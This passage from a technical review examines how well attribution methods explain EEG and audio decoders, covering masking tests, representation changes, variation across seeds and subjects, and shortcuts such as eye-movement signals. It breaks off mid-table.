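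The two studies don't fully agree even about masking with zeros. Cui and colleagues found the absolute gradient mostly no better than random, while Hsieh and colleagues found that it scored well above the random map. This is probably partly because the measures differ. Finding a sensitive electrode improves an unsigned map's score when the measure is a fall in accuracy, but not when it is a correlation with signed changes.

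Both rankings can be correct, for the same reason that gradient and gradient × input ranked the two investments differently. An electrode with a large voltage may matter most when its signal goes to zero, while one with a small voltage but a steep gradient matters most when every electrode's reading is off by a microvolt.

On EEG, gradient maps fail when the test replaces the signal with zeros but perform best when it uses adversarial values. This reversal weakens the claim that gradient maps work on photographs and fail on EEG, because an image result from one kind of test and an EEG result from the other could disagree even if the type of signal made no difference.

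Cui and colleagues conclude that absolute gradients may be unsuitable for explaining EEG decoders, and they question earlier studies that used them. Their conclusion is sound when the aim is to predict what the decoder would do if an electrode went flat, but absolute gradients are better for predicting how it would respond to small amounts of noise at an electrode.

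## The same signal explained in another representation

EEG data sets and photograph collections differ in many ways, so the type of input is rarely the only possible reason for different results. Sound allows a tighter comparison because the same recording can be given to a network as a waveform or as a spectrogram. A single network's waveform attribution map can even be converted into a spectrogram map.

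### Two networks trained on the same recordings

In *AudioMNIST* (2018), Becker and colleagues trained AudioNet on the waveforms of spoken digits and AlexNet on spectrograms of the same recordings. The waveform network identified 92.5% of the digits correctly and the spectrogram network 95.8%. A second task was to tell whether the speaker was a man or a woman. The researchers used LRP maps to guess what each network relied on, then altered the recordings to test their guesses.

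The spectrogram maps suggested that the network used pitch to classify the speaker's sex. Becker and colleagues tested this by rescaling the frequency axis so that men's spectrograms had roughly the pitch of women's and vice versa. Accuracy fell to 20.3%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the network now gave the opposite answer for most speakers. This test, which involved no masking, is strong evidence that the network relied on pitch.

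The waveform maps were harder to read. Relevance was concentrated at the outer edge of the wave, which suggested that the network follows the envelope, the slow rise and fall in loudness. Becker and colleagues then set 1% of the samples to zero. Accuracy was 92% when they chose the samples at random, 85% when they chose the largest ones and 77% when they chose those with the most relevance. Choosing the largest samples is the important control, because zeroing a large sample changes the input more than zeroing a small one. Choosing by LRP relevance lowered accuracy more than choosing by size, so the LRP map held some information about the network. The test still favours LRP, because LRP is closely related to gradient × input.

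AudioNet and AlexNet have different designs, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the input format. Vielhaben and colleagues came closer to doing so by training one design twice to recognise the speaker's sex, once on waveforms (92% accuracy) and once on the magnitudes of each recording's spectrum (98%). They converted the waveform network's attribution maps to frequencies and found an average correlation of only 0.43 with the frequency network's maps. The waveform network relied on the pitch of the voice and its multiples, while the frequency network relied mostly on the pitch. For female speakers, the frequency network also used a band at 18 to 20 Hz, which contains only noise.

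The agreement of 0.43 is hard to interpret without knowing how well two waveform networks trained from different random weights agree. They might not agree much better, in which case the figure would not show that the format changed what the network learned.

Frommholz, Seipel and colleagues (2023), in *XAI-based Comparison of Input Representations for Audio Event Classification*, used recordings of ten kinds of city sound. Their waveform network and their log-mel spectrogram network had almost the same test accuracy, 54.9% and 53.5%. They converted the waveform network's LRP maps to the log-mel grid and found the most relevant frequency for each class:

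| Sound | Waveform network | Log-mel network |
|---|---|---|
| Children playing | 528 Hz | 482 Hz |
| Air conditioner | 201 Hz | 273 Hz |
| Engine idling | 71 Hz | 236 Hz |
| Gun shot | 393 Hz | 102 Hz |
| Car horn | 791 Hz | 201 Hz |
| Drilling | 1,414 Hz | 528 Hz |

Each figure comes from the average position of the top band over many recordings. If half of the drilling maps peaked at low frequencies and half at high frequencies, the average would be a frequency that mattered in none of them.

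After the researchers filtered low frequencies out of the recordings, the waveform network lost 4.4 percentage points and the log-mel network lost 18.2. The cut-off is 3,000 Hz in their text but 300 Hz in their table; 300 Hz is more likely, since all of the waveform network's most relevant frequencies lie below 1,500 Hz. At 300 Hz, the filter removes the most relevant frequency for four classes in the log-mel network and two in the waveform network, which is consistent with the log-mel network's larger loss. But the two extra classes, car horns and gun shots, make up only 204 of the 4,541 test recordings, so these maps can't account for a gap of nearly 14 points.

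Shifting sirens by seven semitones also hurt the log-mel network more (25.0 points against 9.7), and Frommholz and colleagues conclude that this network relies more on pitch. This seems right for these two networks, but the spectrogram may not be the reason, because the log-mel network also has many more parameters (32.1 million against 2.5 million).

The maps also differ in scale, because the waveform network's converted map scores magnitudes while the log-mel map scores logarithms. This could account for some of the disagreement in the table.

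### One network, two maps

The conversion that both studies used needs no second network. Vielhaben and colleagues call it a virtual inspection layer. It works as follows:

1. Transform the waveform $x$ into another representation, such as its spectrum, with an invertible transform $T$.
2. Transform it straight back with $T^{-1}$ and pass the result to the trained network $f$.
3. Treat $T^{-1}$ and $f$ together as a single network that takes the spectrum as its input, and compute an attribution map for that input.

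The two transforms cancel, so $f(T^{-1}(T(x)))=f(x)$ and every prediction stays the same. For LRP, the relevance $R_n$ of each sample determines the relevance of frequency $k$:

$$R_k=\frac{|X_k|}{N}\sum_n\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi kn}{N}+\phi_k\Big)\frac{R_n}{x_n}$$

The cosine, multiplied by $|X_k|/N$, is the part of sample $n$ that comes from frequency $k$. The ratio $R_n/x_n$ acts as a gradient, and for gradient × input it is exactly the gradient. The total relevance stays the same, as expected from Parseval's identity. The ratio is unstable where the waveform crosses zero, which happens often, so the method adds a small constant to the denominator.

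Even with the network, sound and attribution method all fixed, the representation can change which method looks best. Vielhaben and colleagues trained a small network to report which of four frequencies were present in a signal. It was right 99.9% of the time. They then measured the share of positive attribution that fell on the frequencies that were actually there:

| Representation | LRP, integrated gradients and gradient × input | Gradient |
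|---|---|---|
| Spectrum of the whole signal | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Spectrogram, window half the signal | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Spectrogram, window a quarter of the signal | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Spectrogram, window a tenth of the signal | 0.36 | 0.51 |

The gradient scores far below the other methods in the first row and above them in the last. The planted frequencies complete 5, 16, 32 and 53 cycles per signal, and a window one-tenth the length of the signal can only separate frequencies in steps of 10 cycles per signal. Each tone therefore spills over several bins, and the methods that multiply by the input spread their attribution across those bins too. The gradient doesn't depend on how much energy a bin holds, so its score stays the same. Two spectrogram studies could rank these methods in opposite orders just because they chose different windows.

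Real speech gave a more mixed result. For a waveform network that recognises spoken digits, Vielhaben and colleagues zeroed the most relevant features first, and LRP did best, followed by integrated gradients, gradient × input and the gradient. That order held in time and in frequency, and also in time-frequency, apart from a tie for first place. They then started from silence and restored the most relevant features first, so that a larger area under the curve is better:

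| Method | Time | Frequency | Time-frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Gradient × input | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Gradient | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

Their summary ranks the gradient last everywhere, but it comes second in the time domain. Signs may again be the reason, since the two methods that did worst in the time domain are the two that keep the signs of their attributions. The version of LRP they used keeps only positive contributions in the convolutional layers, and "sensitivity", their name for the gradient method, often means an unsigned gradient.

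A change of representation can also make a faithful map much easier to read. Vielhaben and colleagues added low-pitched noise to every spoken zero in the training data, and the resulting network classified 98% of noisy recordings as zero, whatever digit was spoken. The only visible clue in the time-domain map was some relevance in the quiet stretches before and after the word, whereas in the frequency-domain map the relevance was between 0 and 50 Hz, where the noise was.

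### Brain sources instead of electrodes

Kechris and colleagues extend integrated gradients to any representation $z=T(x)$ with a differentiable inverse. Frequencies are complex numbers, so the method gives each one the sum of the attributions for its real part $p_k$ and its imaginary part $q_k$:

$$R_k=\int_0^1\Big[\frac{\partial g}{\partial p_k}(p_k-p'_k)+\frac{\partial g}{\partial q_k}(q_k-q'_k)\Big]d\alpha,\qquad g=f\circ T^{-1}$$

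Here $p'_k$ and $q'_k$ describe the baseline, and the method takes the derivatives along the straight line from the baseline to the input. A linear transform keeps a straight line straight, so for the Fourier transform the method should give the same map as integrated gradients with a virtual inspection layer, and Kechris and colleagues prove that it does.

The two methods' published scores for spoken digits nonetheless differ. On a faithfulness score where lower is better, the virtual layer gets 0.252 for frequencies and the paper's own method gets 0.19. The first figure comes from another study, so a difference in the trained network or the test set-up probably explains the gap. This gap is larger than the one between the virtual layer's scores for LRP (0.205) and integrated gradients (0.252), which is a reason not to read much into small differences between methods across papers.

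For EEG, they use independent component analysis (ICA), which is meant to undo volume conduction. ICA estimates the sources from the recordings, assuming they are statistically independent. The attribution map then scores sources instead of electrodes.

Attributing the output to sources instead of electrodes matters when a decoder uses an electrode only to cancel noise. In the earlier example with $x_1=s+n$ and $x_2=n$, the decoder computed $x_1-x_2$, so both electrodes got weights of equal size. In terms of the sources, the output is $s$, so the gradient is 1 for the brain signal and 0 for the noise. Both maps are faithful, but only the source map shows directly that the noise doesn't affect the output. The source map also depends on ICA having separated the sources well.

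Kechris and colleagues applied this to a transformer that detects epileptic seizures. In one recording, the top-ranked component contained most of the seizure activity, a repeating spike-and-wave pattern at about 4.5 Hz. Components dominated by muscle activity got almost no attribution. They then took the first segment that the network called a seizure in each session and measured how much its seizure probability changed:

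| Change to the recording | Top-ranked component | Random component |
|---|---|---|
| Delete only this component | 0.178 | 0.008 |
| Keep only this component | 0.070 | 0.440 |

The map clearly beats chance. But most components in a seizure recording may be small, and picking the one with the most power could do nearly as well as picking the one with the most attribution. Kechris and colleagues didn't include that control or compare integrated gradients with other attribution methods on these components.

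### Nine copies of one speech network

The correlation of 0.43 between the waveform and frequency networks lacked a baseline, which would be the agreement between networks that share a format. Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) measured something close to this in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*. They fine-tuned wav2vec2, a large pretrained speech network, with nine random seeds on each of three tasks: recognising the speaker's gender, recognising the speaker, and working out what a spoken command asks for. The last task has separate labels for the action, the object and the location. Accuracy was at least 99% on all of them.

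For each test recording, they took the 20% of features with the highest attribution in each network and measured how much these sets overlapped for all 36 pairs of networks. Two random sets would share about 20% of their features. They did this for three inputs to the same network: the waveform, a spectrogram (with an inverse transform in front of the network) and the embedding that wav2vec2's first layers compute from the waveform.

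Overlap was mostly below 0.6 for all three. The main exception was integrated gradients on embeddings in the gender task, which had a median of about 0.7 and a wide spread. The attribution method generally affected overlap more than the input format did. Integrated gradients usually gave the highest overlap, while LIME's was often barely above chance.

Averaging the scores within each word didn't help, although Shen and colleagues expected it to smooth out the noise. In the results they show, which are for embeddings, overlap on the command tasks stayed below 0.6. Masking a whole word at a time and measuring the change in output helped on those tasks, and the differences between the three formats shrank.

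Averaging the scores of a signal's parts can give a different result from masking those parts together when they carry the same information. Suppose that either half of the word "kitchen" is enough for the network to recognise the location. Masking either half alone changes nothing, so the average score is zero, but masking both stops the network from recognising the location. With segments of 10 milliseconds, a word has dozens of these overlapping parts, each with a tiny effect that can easily vary between seeds. The effect of the whole word is large and similar in every network. Converting a waveform to a spectrogram changes how the small effects appear in an attribution map, but doesn't combine them into a large one. This is probably why the choice of feature unit mattered more than the format.

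In *Phoneme Discretized Saliency Maps for Explainable Detection of AI-Generated Voice* (2024), Gupta, Ravanelli and colleagues found a similar benefit in masking tests. They pooled spectrogram maps over phonemes, the individual sounds of speech, and masked the top phonemes completely. Before pooling, removing the parts marked by integrated gradients lowered the detector's class score by about 0.00001 for one voice generator and 0.001 for another. After pooling, the drops were 0.10 and 0.35.

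Much of this gain comes from removing larger pieces, since removing random phonemes already caused drops of 0.037 and 0.27. Gupta and colleagues also chose the pooling rule and whether to drop the signs separately for each generator, based on what scored best. But the original scores were misleading too. In a simpler test, a map correctly located a burst of noise and still scored badly, because masking by the map left some of the noise for the network to detect.

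Low overlap between seeds doesn't prove that the maps are unfaithful, because the networks may really rely on different features. A speaker's voice is present in every word, so a network that uses the start of a sentence may do as well as one that uses the end. Shen and colleagues assume that the nine networks use similar features because their predictions agree, but networks with 99.9% accuracy would agree on nearly every recording even if they used different features. In the gender task, agreement was much weaker on the few recordings that at least one network got wrong, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

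Swapping the maps between networks would help to show whether the networks differ or the attribution method is noisy. If the features marked for network A affect A's output more than B's, and the reverse holds for B, the networks differ. If A's map is no more faithful to A than B's map is, the method is probably noisy. LIME also needs a simpler check, repeated runs on a single network, because its random masks may produce a different map each time.

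### Explanations that play as sound

A map over spectrogram bins can also become a sound that contains only the parts the network supposedly used. Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan (2024), in *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers*, trained a second network to produce such explanations, a method they call L-MAC. It reads the classifier's internal activations and outputs a mask $M$ over the magnitude spectrogram $X$. Adding the original phase back to the masked spectrogram and inverting the transform gives a waveform. The training minimises

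$$\lambda_{\text{in}}\,L\big(f(M\odot X),y\big)-\lambda_{\text{out}}\,L\big(f((1-M)\odot X),y\big)+R(M)$$

where $L$ is the classification loss, $y$ is the classifier's own prediction, $\odot$ multiplies bin by bin and $R$ favours small masks. The kept part should therefore lead to the same prediction and the discarded part should not.

Mancini, Paissan and colleagues (2024), in *LMAC-TD*, replaced the spectrogram mask with SepFormer, a network designed to separate overlapping sounds, which outputs the explanation directly as a waveform. Both studies explain CNN14 on noisy environmental sounds:

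| Method | Clips where confidence rises on the explanation alone | Clips where the prediction stays the same | Drop in class score when the explanation is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0% | 7% | 0.05 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.25% | 13% | 0.07 |
| Grad-CAM | 8.5% | 33% | 0.17 |
| L-MAC | 36.25% | 42% | 0.20 |
| LMAC-TD | 69.75% | 91% | 0.42 |

L-MAC and LMAC-TD have an advantage because their training rewards almost exactly what these scores measure. The scores also put thin maps at a disadvantage. In a test with added white noise, the average mask value was 0.016 for the gradient and 0.18 for Grad-CAM, so the gradient's explanation was close to silence. L-MAC's average was only 0.06, so mask size doesn't explain its lead over Grad-CAM.

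The doubling of the last score from L-MAC to LMAC-TD should also be treated with caution. On clips mixed with speech, Paissan and colleagues found that removing the entire sound lowered the class score by 0.35, yet LMAC-TD reports a drop of 0.43 from removing only part of it. Partial removal can lower the score more than full removal only if the classifier gives the predicted class a fairly high score on silence, which is unlikely with 50 classes. The two evaluations probably differ in some way that neither paper describes. LMAC-TD also did worse than L-MAC on clips with white noise, where confidence rose on 63.5% of its explanations, compared with 83.6% of L-MAC's.

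Paissan and colleagues also repeated the tests with masks on the mel spectrogram that CNN14 takes as input. Among the methods tested on both representations, ranked by the drop in class score, L-MAC came first on each, followed by Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. This is better evidence of a stable ranking than a comparison between data sets, because the classifier and recordings were the same. However, the two representations are closely related, since the mel version only merges neighbouring frequencies.

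Their randomisation test gave the opposite result. They replaced CNN14's weights with random values, starting from the output, and L-MAC's masks soon lost their original focus. Grad-CAM's maps had changed on photographs and simulated EEG, but here they stayed practically unchanged. This counts against the claim that randomisation results carry over from images to sound. One possible reason is that even a random convolutional network responds more strongly where a spectrogram is loud. If the trained network's Grad-CAM map also mostly follows loudness, the maps from the two networks will look alike.

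In *AudioMNIST*'s user study, people found audible explanations easier to interpret than visual maps. Nineteen listeners preferred the best versions of LMAC-TD to L-MAC. Such ratings measure plausibility and sound quality, which can conflict with faithfulness. When Paissan and colleagues fine-tuned L-MAC to sound more like the original recording, its average rating on one set of clips rose from 64.0 to 66.7 out of 100, but the share of explanations that raised the classifier's confidence fell from 36% to 27%.

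## What changes when each person has their own EEG decoder

Shen and colleagues compared nine speech networks that differed only in their random seeds. EEG researchers often have nine networks because nine people took part and each has their own decoder. These decoders differ because the people differ, which affects both the error in a faithfulness score and the range of people the score covers.

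### Why researchers train one decoder per person

The same imagined movement produces different voltages on different heads. Skull thickness and the folding of the cortex affect the strength and sign of the signal each electrode picks up from a given brain source. The cap also sits slightly differently each time. One person's motor rhythm may be at 9 Hz and another's at 12 Hz. A person's recordings also drift between sessions, as electrode contact with the skin changes and the person becomes more practised or tired.

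In the mixing model $x=As+\varepsilon$, every person has a different matrix $A$, so the best decoder for one person may be poor for another. Suppose again that electrode 1 records a brain signal $s$ plus noise $n$, while electrode 2 records only the noise, with a strength and sign that depend on the head:

| Person | Electrode 1 | Electrode 2 | Decoder that recovers $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $s+n$ | $n$ | $x_1-x_2$ |
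| B | $s+n$ | $n/2$ | $x_1-2x_2$ |
| C | $s+n$ | $-n$ | $x_1+x_2$ |

Each decoder works perfectly for its own person. Person A's decoder applied to person C gives $s+2n$, which is noisier than electrode 1 alone.

A subject-specific decoder avoids this mismatch but has to learn from a few hundred trials. Leave-one-subject-out training uses data from everyone except one person and tests on that person, which shows how well the decoder would work for a new user. Hsieh and colleagues trained subject-specific decoders to reduce the effect of differences between people. In *Towards best practice of interpreting deep learning models*, Cui and colleagues trained decoders on data from multiple people to encourage them to learn features that are stable across people.

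*MERIT* (Alavi and Williamson, 2026) presents a decoder that predicts which of four talkers a listener is attending to. A small correction to the EEG channels for each listener raised the part of its accuracy that depended on the EEG from 32.7 to 39.7 percentage points. The correction can't help with a listener the decoder wasn't trained on.

### Which people each result covers

*MAESTRO* (Hassan, Alavi and Williamson, 2026) introduced the recordings used in *MERIT* and tested a simpler decoder on them. Despite its name, the paper's "within-subject" design pools data from all 16 listeners and trains one decoder for everyone.

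| Study | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Hsieh and colleagues, all EEG tasks | One person | The same person |
| Cui and colleagues, motor imagery | Eight people, first session | The ninth person, second session |
| Cui and colleagues, error responses | 16 people | 10 other people |
| Cui and colleagues, drowsiness | 10 people | The eleventh person |
| Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues, fist movements | About 80% of 106 people | About 10%, all new to the model |
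| Hassan and colleagues, "within-subject" | 16 people | The same people, new speech |
| Hassan and colleagues, leave-one-subject-out | 15 people | The sixteenth person, new speech |

Hsieh and colleagues' results therefore apply to decoders fitted to a known user, while Cui and colleagues' apply to decoders used on a new person. In motor imagery, the new person's data also come from a different day, so the design can't separate the effect of a new person from that of a new session. The difference between known and new users may contribute to the two studies' disagreement about how well absolute gradients perform when the test masks with zeros. Neither study tested this by training the same network both ways and comparing the faithfulness scores.

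### The error in one person's score

The motor-imagery recordings contain 288 trials per session, so a subject-specific decoder might have 288 test trials. If its accuracy is $a$ and the number of trials is $T$, the standard error of the accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{T}}$$

ABC and its relatives divide differences in accuracy by the range between intact accuracy and accuracy with everything masked. With four classes, masking everything should leave 25%. The division makes a large difference to people whose decoders barely work:

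| | Decoder at 85% | Decoder at 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of accuracy | 0.021 | 0.028 |
| Normalising range | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Standard error in normalised units | 0.035 | 0.28 |

The raw errors are similar, but the normalised error is eight times larger for the weak decoder. These figures are for a single point on a masking curve. ABC compares two curves over several steps using the same trials, so its error will differ somewhat, but dividing by 0.10 instead of 0.60 still makes it six times larger.

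The range is uncertain too. If the intact and masked accuracies have independent errors, the range of 0.10 has a standard error of about 0.04. With a range of 0.10, a gap of 0.05 between the curves gives an ABC of 0.5. The same gap would give 0.83 if the measured range were 0.06, and 0.36 if it were 0.14.

Now average over nine people, eight at 85% and one at 35%. Treating the ranges as known, the standard error of the average is

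$$\frac{\sqrt{8(0.035)^2+(0.28)^2}}{9}\approx0.033$$

If all nine decoders were at 85%, the error would be 0.012. One weak decoder nearly triples it to 0.033 and accounts for 89% of the variance. Many of the differences between attribution methods in the AIM tables are smaller than that. Comparing two methods on the same trials cancels part of the noise, but the weak decoder still affects which method scores higher far more than the other decoders do.

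A researcher can avoid most of this by averaging the accuracy gaps over people before dividing by the average range. In the example, the error falls to 0.013. This method gives more weight to people with good decoders, so it measures something slightly different. Leaving out people whose decoders fall below a minimum accuracy also works, provided the researcher fixes the minimum before seeing the faithfulness scores. Hsieh and colleagues publish averages over data sets and decoders, with no scores for individuals, so readers can't tell whether a few weak decoders dominate the results.

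Trial noise can also look like a difference between people. With 30 seconds of EEG, Hassan and colleagues' decoder averaged 59.1% accuracy in the pooled design, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points over five folds. In the leave-one-subject-out design, it averaged 61.9%, with a standard deviation of 11.7 points over 16 people. Standard deviations were generally about four times larger for left-out people, which Hassan and colleagues take as a sign that new people are harder to decode.

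Each left-out person has only 20 test trials, compared with 320 in each pooled fold, so the sampling error is four times larger. At 62% accuracy, 20 trials give a standard error of 10.9 points, so nearly all of the 11.7-point spread could be chance. When the decoder also received gaze, head motion and video, the spread was 18.6 points, which is too much for chance alone. People probably did differ in how much their eye and head movements revealed.

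### What nine people can establish

Nine people with 288 trials each provide 2,592 trials, and it is tempting to treat them as 2,592 independent pieces of evidence. They aren't independent, because trials from one person share the same head, cap position and decoder. If $P$ people each contribute $T$ trials, the variance of an average difference between two methods is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{P}+\frac{\sigma^2}{PT}$$

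where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true difference from person to person and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation from trial to trial. Suppose $\tau=0.06$ and $\sigma=0.5$. A calculation that ignores people gives a standard error of 0.010, while the correct one is 0.022. With infinitely many trials from the same nine people it would still be 0.020. Only more people can reduce it much further.

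The simplest analysis computes the difference between the two methods for each person and counts how many people favour each method. If neither method were better, the probability that all nine people would favour the same one is 0.004. The probability is 0.04 for at least eight and 0.18 for at least seven, so a seven-to-two split is no evidence of a difference. Even if all nine favour the same method, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all people who favour it runs from 66% to 100%, so a third of the population might still favour the other.

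A study of nine people can also detect an average difference if it is large. The 95% confidence interval extends 0.77 standard deviations to either side of the average, where the standard deviation is that of the differences measured in each person. The true average difference would have to be about 1.1 standard deviations for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Repeating the analysis with five random seeds or three network designs reduces the noise in each person's result and shows whether it depends on the network, but it doesn't increase the number of people. In leave-one-subject-out folds, any two of the nine decoders share seven of their eight training people. If that shared data leads every decoder to the same odd feature, the result will look like nine replications.

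The number of stimuli can also limit what a result shows. Hassan and colleagues found that accuracy dropped to 42.7% when the attended voice was 10 to 12 decibels above the competing sounds, but was about 54% in both the quietest and the loudest conditions. As they point out, each left-out listener heard the same three test trials in that range. The 16 accuracies are repeated measurements of three trials, so they can't show that the sound level caused the drop.

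For each person and window length, Hassan and colleagues compared EEG alone with whichever of 11 input combinations did best. The best combination won in 75 of 80 cases, but with so few test trials, the best of 11 will often beat EEG alone by luck. The 80 cases also come from only 16 people, since the five window lengths reuse the same recordings.

### Averaging maps is not the same as averaging scores

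A study with one decoder per person can score each person's map on that person's decoder and then average the scores. It can also average the maps first. If $F(f_p,R)$ is the faithfulness of map $R$ to person $p$'s decoder $f_p$, and $\bar R$ is the average map, these are different quantities:

$$\frac1P\sum_p F(f_p,R_p)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac1P\sum_p F(f_p,\bar R)$$

Averaging faithful maps from different people can produce a map that is faithful to none of their decoders. In the two-electrode example, persons A and C have faithful gradient maps of $(1,-1)$ and $(1,1)$. The average is $(1,0)$, which gives electrode 2 no importance, although both decoders lose accuracy without it. Averaging absolute values would fix this case, but if one decoder relies on 9 Hz and another on 12 Hz, the average frequency map still has two peaks and describes neither decoder.

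Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues measured the loss from averaging on LaBraM, the EEG foundation model they explained with relevance propagation. The model had learned from many people's data to tell left from right fist movements, real or imagined. They masked ten electrodes one after another in 596 test trials and averaged the fall in the score the model used to decide. Masking electrodes in random order gave an average fall of 0.052.

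| Map that set the masking order | LRP | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|
| A separate map for each trial | 0.804 | 0.340 |
| One average map for all trials | 0.393 | 0.096 |

The average LRP map still beats the random order easily, while the average gradient × input map barely does. Averaging may not explain the whole drop, because the ranking rule also changed. Electrodes were ranked by signed relevance for individual trials, but only by the size of their relevance for the average map. All these trials went through one shared model, and averaging would probably cause a larger drop if each person had a separate decoder.

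Each person in the study by Mayor-Torres and colleagues had their own network, so averaging the masks across the group may have lost information from the individual maps. A method could therefore do badly in that study even if every individual map was right.

The standard way to study a group in brain imaging is to estimate an effect for each person and then test the effects across people. In *Comparing interpretation methods in mental state decoding analyses with deep learning models*, Thomas, Ré and Poldrack (2022) used this two-stage analysis on functional MRI scans, which track blood oxygen in the brain. They had two data sets of 44 people and one of 58, and held out every fifth person for testing. Gradient-type attribution methods such as SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation produced the maps that best matched the standard analysis of brain activity. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and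 LRP matched it less well but were generally more faithful in tests that masked parts of the scans.

The two-stage analysis would suit EEG faithfulness scores, with one score per person in the first stage. Agreement with known brain activity can't replace those scores, because the more plausible methods in the scan study were often the less faithful ones. *Beyond Accuracy* reports that six EEG foundation models, tested on ten data sets, mostly concentrate relevance on brain regions that suit the task. This makes the maps plausible but doesn't establish that they are faithful.

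### Eyes, muscles and identity

An attribution map can correctly mark an electrode that the decoder relies on, even if the electrode's voltage doesn't come from the brain. The non-brain signals a decoder can use depend on whose data it was trained on. A subject-specific decoder can learn one person's habits, such as tensing the jaw before imagining a left-hand movement. It can also learn slow drift that distinguishes one part of a session from another. A decoder trained on everyone but the test person can't use habits unique to that person, but it can still use eye or muscle activity that most people share.

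Drift can account for much of a decoder's apparent accuracy. Alavi and Williamson cite new runs of five published decoders that use EEG to tell which side a listener is attending to. With the original papers' data splits, the decoders were right 64% to 93% of the time on four listeners. After the researchers held out whole trials and removed other leaks between training and test data, accuracy fell to between 35% and 70%, where guessing gives 50%. Even a faithful attribution map of the original decoders might therefore have shown how they recognised a trial rather than how they recognised attention.

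Early person-by-person studies used relevance maps to look for such problems. According to Cui and colleagues, Sturm and colleagues (2016) traced wrong motor-imagery classifications to visual activity at the back of the head and eye movements at the front. Bang and colleagues (2021) compared the LRP maps of two people to find out why the decoder worked less well for one of them. This comparison can suggest an explanation, but two people are too few to show how common it is.

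Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues had a larger sample. They fine-tuned LaBraM five times on the fist movements. Two runs classified trials from new people with over 70% accuracy, and the other three stayed near 50%. Relevance in the failing runs was strongest around the eyes, while in the successful runs it was stronger on one side of the head, towards the front and temples. The screen had shown a target on the left or right, and the researchers suggest that the failing runs learned from eye movements towards it.

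Looking left shifts the voltage around the eyes in the same direction in nearly everyone, so a decoder that had learned this cue should have worked on new people. The failing runs may instead have memorised individual training trials, which are easy to tell apart when eye signals are large. The attribution map would look the same whether a decoder had learned the cue or memorised the trials.

The successful runs are suspect too, because the electrodes they relied on lie closer to areas of motor cortex linked to eye movements than to the hand area. The researchers tested this by retraining the model 20 times on each of three sets of electrodes:

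| Electrodes | Average accuracy on new people |
|---|---|
| All | 66.4% |
| Only ten electrodes near the face area | 63.5% |
| All except those ten | 58.4% |

The difference between the first and last rows is significant ($p=0.028$), which supports the maps. A control that removed ten other electrodes would have made the result stronger. The experiment also does not show whether the signal comes from the brain or from the jaw muscles, which lie under some of the same electrodes.

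The study's statistics also don't show whether the relevance pattern would hold for a new group of people. The study tested whether particular electrodes had consistently high relevance over 15 training runs, but every run used the same test participants. A significant result therefore means only that retraining tends to produce the same pattern.

When a data set pools people, a decoder can use a person's identity as a shortcut if identity predicts the label. Alavi and Williamson found that a classifier could tell with 90% accuracy which of 16 listeners a stretch of raw EEG came from, compared with 6% for guessing. Part of their network's training was to match EEG with the speech the listener heard, which it could have done partly by recognising the listener. They prevented this by drawing each training batch from one person.

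The danger is greater in clinical data, where a person usually has one diagnosis for the whole recording. If parts of the same recording appear in both training and test data, a decoder can give the right diagnosis just by recognising the patient. Testing on new patients prevents this, but a decoder can still use differences in how healthy and ill people behave during a recording.

Schirrmeister and Ball (2025), in *New avenues for understanding what deep networks learn from EEG*, found a feature that could be of that sort. They trained networks on 2,993 clinical recordings to tell normal from abnormal EEG, then had one network generate a typical example of each class. The examples differed in familiar rhythms and in very slow activity, below 0.5 Hz, at the front of the head. In the actual recordings, this slow activity was also stronger in the healthy group. Signals from slow eye movements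 are strongest at the same electrodes, so the difference may reflect eye movements more than brain activity.

### Does a listening decoder use the EEG at all?

The four-talker task has a shortcut that lets a decoder beat chance without using the EEG. The decoder receives the listener's EEG and each talker's loudness curve, and picks the curve that fits best. While preparing the sounds, Hassan and colleagues accidentally clipped the peaks of the attended voice but not those of the others. A simple classifier that saw only the audio picked the attended talker in 56% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing. After they gave all four curves the same distribution of values, the classifier's accuracy fell to 26%.

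Both studies check for such shortcuts by permuting the recordings. Each test window gets the EEG from another window but keeps its own audio and its own correct answer. The contribution of the EEG is the resulting loss of accuracy:

$$C=\mathrm{Acc}(\text{own EEG})-\mathrm{Acc}(\text{EEG from another window})$$

This is a masking test that treats the whole recording as one feature and replaces it with real EEG, which avoids the unnatural inputs that masking with zeros creates. In the leave-one-subject-out design, the replacement comes from the same person.

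Alavi and Williamson first ran a standard network on the audio with the clipping left in. It reached 49.9% accuracy, twice the chance level, but permuting the EEG changed none of its decisions, so the EEG's contribution was zero. A faithful EEG map of this network would be blank. Researchers often rescale maps to run from 0 to 1 before drawing them, which could turn negligible scores into a convincing scalp pattern. It makes sense to run the permutation test before computing any map.

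With the audio corrected, the EEG does contribute. Hassan and colleagues permuted all the listener's signals together. For five-second windows and new listeners, the contribution was 11.1 points with EEG alone and 25.4 points with gaze, head motion and video added. Permuting the signals together doesn't show which one is responsible, so Alavi and Williamson permuted them separately and divided the credit using Shapley values. EEG alone contributed 39.7 points. Adding eye, head and video data raised accuracy from 69% to 82% but reduced the EEG's contribution to 22.2 points. The largest contribution, 28.7 points, came from the part of the scene the listener was looking at.

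Alavi and Williamson conclude that the larger decoder relies less on the EEG. The fall in the EEG's credit is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because Shapley values split credit between signals that carry the same information. If EEG and gaze each contribute 40 points alone and only 40 together, each gets 20, even if the network uses the EEG exactly as before.

The permutation test shows that a decoder uses the recording, but the useful part of the recording may not be brain activity. Alavi and Williamson therefore also reversed the delay. The brain responds to speech after hearing it, so they trained one version of the decoder that could only use EEG from 125 to 1,109 milliseconds after the sound, and a mirror-image version that could only use EEG from before it. They repeated this on two older public data sets, KU Leuven and DTU, in which people listened to one of two talkers. In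 the strictest version of the test, both candidate sounds came from the attended talker at different times:

| Recordings | Contribution, EEG after the sound | Contribution, EEG before the sound |
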